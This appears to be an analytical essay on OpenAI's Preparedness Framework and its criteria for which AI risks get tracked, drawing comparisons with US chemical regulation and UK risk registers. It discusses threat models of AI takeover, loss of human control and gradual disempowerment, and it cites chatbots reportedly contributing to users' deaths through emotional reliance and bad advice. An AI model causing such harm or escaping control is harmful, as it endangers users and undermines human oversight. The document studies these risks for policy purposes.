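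These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is no better an estimate of total harm than the number of distressed users. But a court can examine a single death in detail, including the messages that preceded it, without requiring that 50 people died in the same incident. Lawsuits may therefore reveal more than population statistics about how a chatbot contributed to particular deaths, although they usually begin after somebody has been hurt.

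### OpenAI's reasons for a high threshold

OpenAI defends its threshold in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework. It says it sets "a high bar" to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their magnitude. Its other safety work covers many harms below that level.

The argument has some force. OpenAI estimates that a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known ones could cause millions of deaths. Even a small chance of that can outweigh a certain loss of 2,000 lives. If a model created a 1% chance of an attack that killed a million people, the expected death toll would be 10,000. A longer list would also leave the Safety Advisory Group less time for each danger. The changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in 2025 support the other half of the argument, because they show that it does substantial work on harms it doesn't track.

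However, the footnote only justifies handling harms elsewhere if they fall below the threshold, and a diffuse harm may exceed it in total. In the invented example, the chatbot kills as many people every year as a catastrophe that OpenAI would regard as severe. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that ordinary safety work may be a better way to prevent these deaths, because a company can correct a chatbot's replies gradually but cannot recall a pathogen. But that argument concerns how fast the harm happens and whether it can be repaired, which OpenAI considers under a separate criterion.

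Even with a high threshold, the company needs to estimate how large a diffuse harm is. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether emotional reliance and bad advice contribute to 20 deaths a year or 2,000, and so whether they fall below the threshold. OpenAI has published the number of users who show signs of distress and the share of replies that break its rules, but not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harms. The Preparedness Framework does not specifically require such an estimate.

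## "Net new": harms that existed before AI

OpenAI's fourth criterion excludes outcomes that people could already bring about without frontier AI. OpenAI asks whether people could achieve the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with tools such as those of 2021. Fraud, faked photographs and discrimination in hiring are all much older than AI, but they can still pass if AI makes them much larger in scale, much cheaper or possible for new people.

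The criterion is based on marginal risk, also called counterfactual risk, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk without it. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year without a model and a 1.2% chance after the model's release, the model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, a sixth of the total.

There is a good case for holding a laboratory responsible first for the harm its models add. Withdrawing a model does not prevent harm that would have happened anyway. Without the "net new" criterion, almost every crime would be a candidate for tracking, because a criminal can ask a chatbot for help with nearly anything. When OpenAI announced the criteria, it said they identify the capabilities it should prioritise preparing for "in advance". Novelty is relevant to that because banks, police forces and courts have long experience of fraud, but nobody has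 much experience of beginners who can get expert virology advice from a model at any hour.

However, marginal risk is a matter of degree, while OpenAI's criterion is either met or not. If trained chemists could already make a nerve agent in 2021 and a model doubles their chance of success, the marginal risk may be large even though the outcome was possible before. Read literally, the criterion also covers a model that makes an old fraud 1% cheaper, because nobody could commit it "for that cost" before. OpenAI doesn't specify how big the change has to be.

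### Fraud, sexual images and discrimination

Lower costs can make an unprofitable fraud profitable. In an invented example, a fraudster pays an accomplice $5 an hour to win strangers' trust through weeks of friendly messages. Each target takes 20 hours, which costs $100. If one target in a hundred eventually hands over $5,000, the fraudster collects an average of $50 per target and loses $50. If an AI model can do the same work for $1 per target, the fraudster makes an average of $49 on each one and has a reason to contact as many people as possible.

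At a hundredth of the cost, the fraudster can profit from deceiving people who were previously not worth the effort. This seems net new in both cost and scale. A sceptic could answer that criminal gangs already ran large call centres with very cheap labour in 2021. OpenAI would therefore need to know what fraud cost then and how much of that cost a model removes. It could find out by measuring how long a model can sustain a convincing deception, and at what price. The losses would still have to be large enough to count as severe.

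Non-consensual sexual images are a harder case. People could use photo editing software to paste a face onto a naked body long before AI, and by 2019 they could buy software that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. That software used AI, but not frontier AI, so it belongs in the 2021 baseline. By then, an unskilled person could make a crude fake at little cost. Since then, fakes have mainly improved in quality and range, and now include convincing video. OpenAI doesn't mention quality among its examples, but the phrase "as described" could cover it.

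Which models people use also matters. If a small image model that anyone can download is good enough to make the images, AI has made the harm worse but frontier AI may have added little. A laboratory can't offer that excuse if its own product makes them on request. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) places deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) under "AI resilience", separately from frontier model safety.

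Discriminatory decisions look like the least novel of the three, since employers, landlords and lenders have always been able to discriminate without software. But suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her because of her background. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

If all ten rely on the same model, and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 20%. The average employer is no more biased than before, but some applicants can no longer get around the bias by trying elsewhere. Real employers would fall between these extremes, because they use different models and people still make some decisions.

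Discrimination by hiring software could count as an old harm or a new one, depending on how OpenAI describes it. Employers have unfairly rejected qualified applicants for centuries, but one model excluding the same people from most jobs in an industry might be new. The phrase "threat actor" also fits badly, because an employer with a biased tool may not intend any harm. OpenAI mentions preventing bias in its products as part of its work outside the framework, and doesn't apply the five criteria to discrimination.

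Whether a harm counts as net new can therefore depend on how detailed its description is, since almost any harm is old under a broad enough description and new under a detailed enough one. OpenAI writes the descriptions itself and has published no rule for how detailed they should be.

### New outcomes from existing routes

This criterion appears to contradict the High threshold. A capability qualifies for tracking only if it creates a net new risk, but a model reaches High when it significantly increases "existing risk vectors", meaning routes to severe harm that already exist.

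The criterion's wording about scale, actor and cost mostly explains how a harm that existed before AI can count as net new. If a High model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, the harm is new because of who can cause it. If the model helps criminals carry out more cyberattacks, the scale is new even though the attacks may be familiar.

On that reading, fraud should be able to pass too. Automating existing frauds and multiplying their number is very close to what OpenAI fears from a model that reaches its High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI could reply that cybersecurity qualifies because of its Critical threshold, which concerns new routes to harm without ready precedent, and that High is an earlier stage of the same danger. Fraud has no obvious equivalent of Critical. But this reply makes the criterion narrower than the one OpenAI wrote, since greater scale or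 lower cost would no longer be enough. If fraud should stay off the list, the reason has to come from one of the other criteria.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Marginal risk depends on the baseline a model is compared with, which can be fixed (the world at a particular date) or moving (the world just before each release).

Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the previous model did. A company that uses a moving baseline, comparing each model only with the one before it, could call every release a small change. But after ten models, the attack would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely as it was at the start. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline shows the whole increase, so the company can't justify a new model by pointing to the risk its last one already added.

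OpenAI uses both kinds.

| Decision | What OpenAI compares with |
|---|---|
| Whether a risk is net new | Existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021", without frontier AI |
| High in biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| High in cybersecurity | Existing bottlenecks, with no year given |
| High in self-improvement | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| Whether safeguards are sufficient | Includes the risk from other companies' models |

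The criterion's baseline is ambiguous. The words "currently" and "existing" suggest that it moves over time, but the criterion gives 2021, a fixed date, only as an example. Leaving frontier AI out of the comparison helps, because OpenAI can't call a danger old merely because last year's leading model could already cause it. But a model that was among the best in 2023 is now far behind the frontier, and somebody could argue that it has become an ordinary existing tool. Making 2021 the required baseline would remove the ambiguity.

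A fixed 2021 baseline may overstate a model's effect if laboratory equipment has since become cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI. It also does little to show whether withholding one particular model would protect anyone, since an attacker may be able to use a competitor's. OpenAI's mixture is sensible in principle because a fixed baseline is better for deciding which dangers to watch, while current conditions matter more for deciding what a safeguard can achieve.

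### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's safeguards could weaken because its standard for them depends partly on what other developers do. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' protections. A separate clause on marginal risk covers the possibility of another developer building or releasing a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this could greatly increase the danger in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

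If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

1. It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause affects safeguards, not eligibility, so a rival's release doesn't remove a category from the tracked list. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for a cyberattack, strict refusals by OpenAI will mostly send attackers to that model while inconveniencing people who defend networks.

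The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level or below, but it doesn't keep them near their original level. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI was at 90 when a careless rival released a model at 20, OpenAI could drop to 25 and still satisfy the condition. Other companies with the same policy could do the same, until the whole industry was only slightly more careful than its least careful member.

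The first condition should stop most of that, although OpenAI makes the assessment itself. The condition's reliance on marginal reasoning is also a weakness. Once one dangerous model is widely available, each further company can plausibly argue that its own release adds little. Each may be right, but together the releases make the capability easier to find, cheaper and harder to withdraw. OpenAI would have to assess that combined effect as well as its own contribution.

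### Chemicals already on the market

American chemical regulation shows what can happen when officials examine new hazards more closely than old ones. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 so that the EPA could control dangerous industrial chemicals. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the reviews began in 1979, and manufacturers could keep selling them without review.

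Before the EPA could require tests on an existing chemical, it had to formally find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. *TSCA 2.0* (Schmidt, 2016) explains that the agency often lacked the data to show that a chemical might be risky, and couldn't get the data without showing it. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), US Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported that a testing rule could take two to ten years to finish.

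By then, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%. It had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, but had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new ones. The counts of existing and new chemicals aren't strictly comparable, because action on a new chemical could be much milder than a ban. The EPA also didn't know a great deal about the new chemicals. Companies didn't have to test them before giving notice, so the agency often estimated their toxicity from similar molecules.

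The protection for old products extended even to asbestos, which was already a known human carcinogen when the EPA tried to ban products containing it in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency for not adequately considering less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. According to Schmidt, the EPA did not attempt another comprehensive ban under the old law.

Voluntary testing helped only partly. Companies agreed to provide basic data on many of the roughly 2,800 chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities, but Stephenson noted that no company was willing to provide data on more than 200 of them. GAO's later summary of the EPA's progress, *Chemical Regulation*, reported that the agency had chosen 83 existing chemicals for risk assessment in 2012 and would need at least ten years to finish them at its current pace.

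Congress changed the law in June 2016. The EPA's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* summarises the reform, which requires the agency to evaluate existing chemicals by enforceable deadlines. The EPA can now order companies to produce data without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. It no longer weighs costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy.

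The backlog remained large. The reform requires the EPA to have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time, each of which may take up to three years. At that minimum pace, the agency would finish about seven a year and need more than 13 years to evaluate the 90 chemicals on its list of early candidates. GAO later found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals since 2016 and had struggled to recruit enough staff.

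Reviews of new chemicals were also late, and GAO warned that such delays could give existing chemicals an advantage over "potentially safer new chemicals", according to Mondaq's *GAO WatchBlog Item Looks at Earlier Report on EPA's New Chemicals Program*. A Senate committee's draft bill would make further changes, mainly to how the EPA reviews new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (February 2026).

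The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company that sells an old chemical is responsible for it, whereas OpenAI isn't responsible for fraud that people commit without its models. It would be unreasonable to expect a laboratory to address every old crime the way the 2016 reform made the EPA address old chemicals.

But a laboratory can fall into a similar trap with data. If it assumes that fraud is an old harm, it has less reason to measure how much cheaper its models make it, and without that measurement nobody can show that the fraud is new in cost or scale. The 2016 reform suggests a modest remedy. It has the EPA sort existing chemicals into high and low priority before fully evaluating any of them. A laboratory could do the same for old harms by estimating how much each major model changes their cost, their scale and the skill they require compared with 2021. Only the harms with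 large changes would need a full threat model.

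## "Instantaneous or irremediable": harm that builds up slowly

A harm that is plausible, measurable, severe and new can still be left off OpenAI's list if it happens gradually and people could repair it. The fifth criterion requires that an outcome's severe harms either be felt as soon as it happens or be "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Mowshowitz says Meta was the first to propose this requirement.

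### What the "or" lets in

The criterion is often read as a ban on slow harms, but the "or" makes it narrower than that.

| | People could repair the damage | People could not repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Qualifies, e.g. a cyberattack that closes banks for a week | Qualifies, e.g. a nerve gas attack |
| Gradual | Does not qualify, e.g. a fall in wages that retraining could reverse | Qualifies, e.g. a permanent loss of human control over several years |

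OpenAI has already justified tracking AI self-improvement partly by calling the risk "potentially irremediable", so the harm only had to be possibly irremediable. A new pathogen might also have to qualify as irremediable rather than instantaneous, because a pandemic takes months to kill most of its victims. OpenAI says there would be "few available societal safeguards" against an attack with such a pathogen.

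It is less clear when an outcome has happened. Suppose that AI-written news drives a country's local newspapers out of business over ten years. If the outcome is the first closure, most of the harm comes later. If the outcome is a country without local newspapers, people feel the harm at once, because the outcome is itself the harm. On that second reading, almost any harm would be instantaneous and the criterion would exclude almost nothing, so OpenAI presumably treats the outcome as happening nearer the start.

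The meaning of "remediate" matters even more for diffuse harm. The hypothetical chatbot causes 2,000 deaths a year among a billion users. Nobody can reverse those deaths, but the developer can prevent next year's by correcting the model. The word "inevitable" suggests that OpenAI is concerned with future harm, in which case the chatbot does not meet the criterion. The same could be true every year that a correction remained possible, even if nobody made it.

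"Feasible" is also vague. A government may have the money and legal power to retrain a million workers but lack the majority in parliament to do it. Version 2 doesn't specify whether a remedy has to be likely or only possible.

OpenAI judges whether a harm can be remedied when it decides what to track, usually long before the harm is visible. The company knows a good deal about the remedies for a dangerous model, since it controls most of them, but for a slow social harm it has to predict what legislatures, schools, employers and courts will do over many years. The framework sets no time horizon or standard of evidence for this prediction. OpenAI's periodic reviews of the tracked list help only if one takes place while the remedy still works.

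### When a remedy expires

Some harms are easy to repair at first but become impossible to repair as they build up. In a hypothetical profession, firms use AI for the simple work that beginners used to learn from, and stop training most beginners. Each year the profession loses 5% of its original experienced staff. Once 60% have gone, too few remain to teach a new generation. Rebuilding the training system takes six years, and the losses continue during that time.

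| Year | Experienced staff lost | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Firms stop training most beginners |
| 6 | 30% | Last chance to start rebuilding |
| 8 | 40% | Employers notice a shortage |
| 12 | 60% | Too few teachers remain |
| 14 | 70% | A rebuilding effort begun in year 8 would take effect |

The latest year in which a rescue can begin is the time to the point of no return minus the time the remedy takes:

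60 ÷ 5 − 6 = 6 years.

Employers notice the problem two years after that. In practice nobody would know the 60% figure either. If the true point of no return were somewhere between 40% and 80%, the deadline would fall between year 2 and year 10.

If OpenAI assessed this harm in year 2, it could truthfully say that a feasible remedy existed and leave the harm untracked. By year 8, the harm would qualify as irremediable, but tracking it would no longer help much.

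OpenAI could avoid this by judging the outcome as it would be in year 12, after the point of no return. The harm would then meet the criterion from the beginning. This reading fits the words "once realized" better, and it matches how OpenAI treated self-improvement, which it listed before any model had reached even the High threshold. But it requires someone to recognise that a point of no return exists, and people disagree about whether most social harms have one.

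### Two British lists

The British government has kept sudden and slow risks in separate documents since 2025. Its National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document officials use for emergency planning. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

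The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious events over the next two years and of all other events over the next five, because malicious threats can change faster.

The UK government defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, lists 26 of them under seven themes, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and the use of AI. It contains full entries for 25, and the government was still reviewing the other, on end-to-end encryption.

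Until 2025 there was no such list, a gap that a House of Lords committee had complained about in 2021. At that time officials assessed every risk over two years. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the government's civil emergencies secretariat, defended the practice to the committee, saying that uncertainty grows over longer periods. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told it, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, concluded that the short window led officials to underrate chronic risks. It recommended a five-year window for the main assessment, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic risks and several other kinds.

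Simple arithmetic supports the committee. Suppose a harm costs £1 billion in its first year and its annual cost then rises by £1 billion each year. The total is £3 billion over two years, £15 billion over five and £120 billion over fifteen. An official who counted only the first two years would see a fortieth of the 15-year total, and would probably rank the harm below a severe storm.

The committee also wanted officials to group risks using a scheme devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. He rates each risk on nine properties, including, as separate items, how long the damage lasts, whether people can reverse it, and how long it takes to appear. His "Cassandra" class covers likely and serious risks that cause little public concern because the damage comes late, such as climate change. His "Pandora's box" class covers damage that is lasting and irreversible but highly uncertain,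 and includes persistent organic pollutants, for which persistence is itself a reason for listing. In Renn's scheme, a long delay is a reason to manage a risk differently. OpenAI's criterion combines delay and reversibility in a single yes-or-no question, so a long delay counts against tracking a harm unless someone can show that the harm is irreversible.

### What a chronic listing lacks

In response to the committee's complaint, the government has done little more than write down the slow risks. Listing a risk as acute still leads to much more work.

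| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Scores for likelihood and impact, based on a reasonable worst case | Current evidence and possible futures, without scores |
| Time covered | Two or five years | No fixed window |
| Responsibility | A lead department owns each risk | The entry on AI names no owner |
| Outside review | Expert panels with independent chairs | Academic experts helped to test the evidence |
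| Response | Emergency plans and checks on whether services could cope | Examples of measures, which may not be current policy |

The ownership rule is firm for acute risks. In *Department of Health and Social Care*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Smyth (2025) confirmed that each risk in the register has a designated owner inside the lead department. In its progress report on resilience, the UK government (2026) described checking 23 national response capabilities, such as the ability to deal with floods or mass casualties, against the worst cases planners assume. It described no equivalent check for chronic risks.

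The government left out the scores because it considers estimates of probability less useful for systemic, lasting risks, which are already happening. Asking how likely climate change is over the next five years, for example, makes little sense. Officials instead held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. That is sensible, but without a score nobody can tell whether a chronic risk has become worse since the last edition or passed a level that calls for action. The next edition is due before the end of the current Parliament.

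In the AI entry, officials discuss biased decisions, disinformation, crime, energy use, inequality, job losses and lower income tax revenue. They call it crucial to monitor AI's influence on employment. They give three examples of mitigation, none of which is designed to deal with job losses: the AI Security Institute, a laboratory for AI in the health service, and another for AI and cyber security.

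Listing a risk as chronic still has some effect. Whenever officials update an acute risk, its owner must now give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make the event worse. The assessment of a cyberattack therefore has to cover AI, even though AI isn't listed as an acute risk. Some chronic risks also have strong rules elsewhere. Climate change, for example, has legally binding carbon budgets and an independent committee that reports on them.

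Separate lists of acute and chronic risks cause problems when one technology can do both kinds of harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that the 2023 register listed no AI risks as acute, although AI could make accidents and cyberattacks worse. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis, the minister, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI "as a chronic risk", and pointed to a separate AI risk register kept by the technology department (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But some ways of losing control of AI would be very sudden. Officials had classified AI as a whole, whereas OpenAI's criterion at least applies to a particular outcome.

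### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that a slow harm from AI could become permanent comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require an AI system to seize power, deceive anyone or even disobey. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
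2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and thought. Firms and governments that hold back fall behind those that don't, so most of them adopt it.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people lose the power to influence them. A strike achieves little if the employer can run without its staff.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI use their wealth to influence laws and culture, and the new laws and culture make it easier to replace more people.
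5. Eventually people can't regain their influence, because they have lost the means by which they would have done so.

States funded mainly by oil offer some support for the third step. Rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes often pay less attention to what the citizens want. Norway is a counterexample, since it has enormous oil revenues and remains a responsive democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, ministries and army, so it is only a partial test of the argument.

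A deeper objection is that if AI systems do what people ask, people could use them to understand what is happening, bargain and draft better laws. Shareholders and voters would still have legal control, and could tell their AI systems to look after human interests. The danger would then be that a few owners hold most of the power, which is a serious but familiar problem, different from humanity as a whole losing control.

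Kulveit and colleagues base their answer on competition. An owner who spends heavily on human welfare grows more slowly than one who reinvests everything, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. This is convincing for a single firm but weaker for a large group of countries acting together, and slower growth does not mean losing everything. The argument makes a real loss of influence believable, but the claim that it would be permanent is the least well supported of the five steps.

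Whether gradual disempowerment meets OpenAI's criterion depends on that claim. If the fifth step is right, the harm is irremediable and qualifies however slowly it happens, but it doesn't qualify if people could reverse it through elections and laws. Since OpenAI accepted "potentially irremediable" for self-improvement, it would be inconsistent to demand proof of permanence here. Gradual disempowerment would more likely fail because nobody has a capability evaluation that tracks it, as testing one model can't show how much a parliament still depends on its voters.

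### Accumulative risk

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, AI gradually causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each makes society less able to cope with the others. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, causes a sudden collapse from which society can't recover.

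Suppose, for illustration, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses eight a year to AI-related harms and repairs five. The net loss of three a year leaves it with 70 points after ten years and 49 after seventeen. It would survive a 50-point shock after ten years but not after seventeen.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about the rate of repair. If the society could repair eight points a year instead of five, no damage would accumulate. Societies do repair themselves. Banks improve their fraud checks, courts develop new rules, and people learn to distrust fake videos. Kasirzadeh explains how damage could build up faster than people repair it, but doesn't measure either rate. The account is also so broad that almost any harm from AI could count as a contribution, which limits its usefulness to a committee choosing what to test.

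A laboratory might also reply that it already covers the shock; OpenAI, for example, tracks cybersecurity. This is only partly true, because the thresholds depend on what the model can do. If the society under attack becomes weaker every year, a model that was safe enough in year 10 could be too dangerous in year 17, even if it hasn't improved.

The result under the fifth criterion depends on whether OpenAI judges the harms together or separately. The final collapse is sudden and irreversible, so it would qualify easily. But each contributing harm is gradual and looks repairable, and OpenAI assesses capabilities area by area. It could correctly reject each harm and still miss the combination.

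### Jobs for young workers

Economists can already measure the effect of AI on young people's jobs, unlike either of these scenarios. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

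A 19% gap like this compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If, hypothetically, employment fell from 100 to 89 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 110 in other jobs, the first group would be 19% below the second, although it had shrunk by only 11%.

Evidence from France is weaker. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Both findings can be true, because hiring changes long before the size of the workforce does. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year to replace those who leave, and cuts that hiring by a tenth, its workforce shrinks by 1% in a year.

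The Canadian findings raise more doubt about whether AI is the cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which should have been largely spared if AI were the main cause. A weak economy would affect both kinds of jobs. Higher interest rates or a correction after the post-pandemic hiring boom could also affect both.

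These results cover different countries and use different measures and comparison groups, so they don't flatly contradict one another. Together they make it fairly likely that AI has reduced openings for some young workers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

On this evidence, the harm would probably fail OpenAI's fifth criterion, because it is gradual and governments can respond, for example by paying firms to train beginners. The damage to individuals can still last. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who left university during a recession earned less for about ten years. The harm would be even worse if firms stopped producing experienced workers altogether, as in the invented profession.

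The dispute over causes delays a decision because each rival explanation makes it harder to show that the harm meets the plausibility criterion, and because the choice of remedy depends on the cause. Lower interest rates may restore hiring if borrowing costs are to blame, but may do much less if a model now does the beginners' work. Until economists settle the cause, nobody can say with confidence whether a feasible remedy exists. Settling it may take several more years of data, leaving less time for a remedy.

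### Time for others to act

The best argument for the criterion is that other institutions have time to respond to slow harms. A laboratory has to prepare safeguards before a model helps someone release a pathogen, because there may be no chance to pass a law afterwards. But if a model slowly reduces hiring, statisticians can measure the change, unions can bargain, and parliaments can change tax and training policy. Mowshowitz, otherwise a severe critic of the framework, accepts that it makes sense to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts.

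These institutions are often better suited than laboratories to dealing with slow harms. A laboratory has no mandate to decide how many junior accountants a country should have, and delaying one model would achieve little if employers could buy a similar one elsewhere. People also disagree about whether some slow changes are harmful, and voters and legislators should have more say in that than a company's safety committee.

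Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and scientists now expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The harm was slow and global, and the treaty took 13 years, but that turned out to be soon enough. With PFOS, another slow harm, restrictions came only after the chemical had spread to the Arctic.

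Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and trace it to particular gases, and manufacturers developed substitutes. AI companies hold much of the equivalent evidence about their own products, such as which tasks customers hand over completely and how quickly the share of such tasks is growing. A laboratory that leaves slow harms to other institutions has good reason to give them that evidence early.

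OpenAI could do this without tracking every slow harm. None of its current Research Categories deals with jobs or the gradual loss of human influence, but it could add one that does. It could then publish what it knows, name the institution it expects to act, and estimate how long the remedy would take. If the estimate were six years, as in the invented profession, a review in year 8 would be too late.

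## How the criteria combine, and who answers for an exclusion

OpenAI tracks a capability only if a risk from it meets all five criteria, so a single "no" is enough to exclude the risk. Pilots follow the same kind of rule before take-off, because flying with a faulty engine is much worse than a needless delay. But OpenAI's rule requires every check to pass before it takes the cautious option, which is monitoring. A mistaken "no" therefore leaves a danger unmonitored, and each extra criterion adds another chance of making that mistake.

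### Five judgments in a row

Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard is real and belongs on the list. OpenAI judges it separately against each criterion, and each judgment is right 90% of the time. The chance that the hazard passes all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

OpenAI would miss 41% of real hazards despite rarely being wrong about any one criterion. To catch 90% of them, it would have to judge each criterion correctly about 98% of the time.

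A more lenient rule could list any hazard that passes at least four criteria. This adds the five ways in which exactly one judgment can go wrong:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 92%.

The lenient rule also lets in more harmless candidates. If each judgment wrongly passes a harmless candidate 30% of the time, the chance of a false listing is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, when all five must pass. Under the four-of-five rule it is

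0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 3.1%.

The table applies both rules to 100 candidates, of which 20 are real hazards and 80 are harmless.

| Average result | All five must pass | Four of five must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards listed | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| Real hazards missed | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| Harmless candidates listed | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The lenient rule finds between six and seven more real hazards and adds about two false listings.

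### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that the five judgments are independent, which is unrealistic because the same people make them, mostly from the same evidence. Someone who finds a story about an AI-assisted pandemic convincing will probably also consider the harm severe and new.

If the five judgments always agreed, both rules would list 90% of real hazards and 30% of harmless candidates. If the judgments agreed completely for half of the candidates and were independent for the rest, the all-must-pass rule would list 75% of real hazards and 15% of harmless candidates, and the four-of-five rule would list 91% and 17%. The all-must-pass rule would still miss more real hazards, but the gap would be half as large as with fully independent judgments, and the rule would no longer exclude nearly all harmless candidates. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely its judgments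 agree in practice.

A deeper problem is that the calculation treats every rejection of a real hazard as an error. The "measurable" criterion concerns whether OpenAI can do anything useful with the hazard, and "net new" concerns how much of the harm comes from frontier AI, so even a grave hazard can correctly fail either one. A rule that requires passing every criterion will then exclude it every time.

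A four-of-five rule would list such a hazard about 66% of the time, if the judges were right 90% of the time on each of the other four criteria. But it would also list harms that fail only on severity. For example, a model might let anyone forge a perfect parking permit in seconds. That harm is plausible, measurable, immediate and new in how easily it can be done, but it is too minor to justify a safety programme.

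Counting how many criteria a hazard meets is a poor remedy, because the criteria are not interchangeable. A laboratory could instead require plausibility and severity for every listing, and use the other three criteria to choose its response. A severe hazard that has no test needs research into tests. One that mostly existed already needs a comparison with what people could do before, and one that develops slowly needs long-term data and an early warning to whoever can act.

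### When a false alarm is worth its cost

How strict the rule should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *F* the loss from listing a harmless one, and *M* the loss from leaving a real one off. *M* is the harm that tracking would have prevented, minus the burden of tracking.

If the laboratory lists the hazard, its expected loss from error is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. Listing is better when

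*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that tracking a capability costs $50 million in tests, staff and delays. A real hazard could cause $200 billion in damage, and tracking it would lower the chance of that damage by one percentage point. Tracking would then prevent an average of $2 billion in harm, so *M* is $1.95 billion. The laboratory should list the hazard if the probability that it is real exceeds

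50 ÷ (50 + 1,950) = 2.5%.

In the example with 100 candidates, an average of 6.6 real hazards and 2.3 harmless candidates pass exactly four of the five criteria. About 74% of the candidates that fail only one criterion are therefore real hazards, but the all-must-pass rule rejects them. About 12% of the candidates that pass exactly three are also real hazards. With these invented costs, the laboratory should list any candidate that passes three or more.

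The formula also shows why tractability deserves some weight. If the laboratory had only a poor test, so that tracking lowered the chance of disaster by 0.04 percentage points, tracking would prevent an average of $80 million in harm. *M* would fall to $30 million and the required probability would rise to 62.5%. So OpenAI has a reason to care how well it can measure a hazard. But a slightly worse test should raise the required probability only slightly, whereas failing the "measurable" criterion excludes the hazard altogether.

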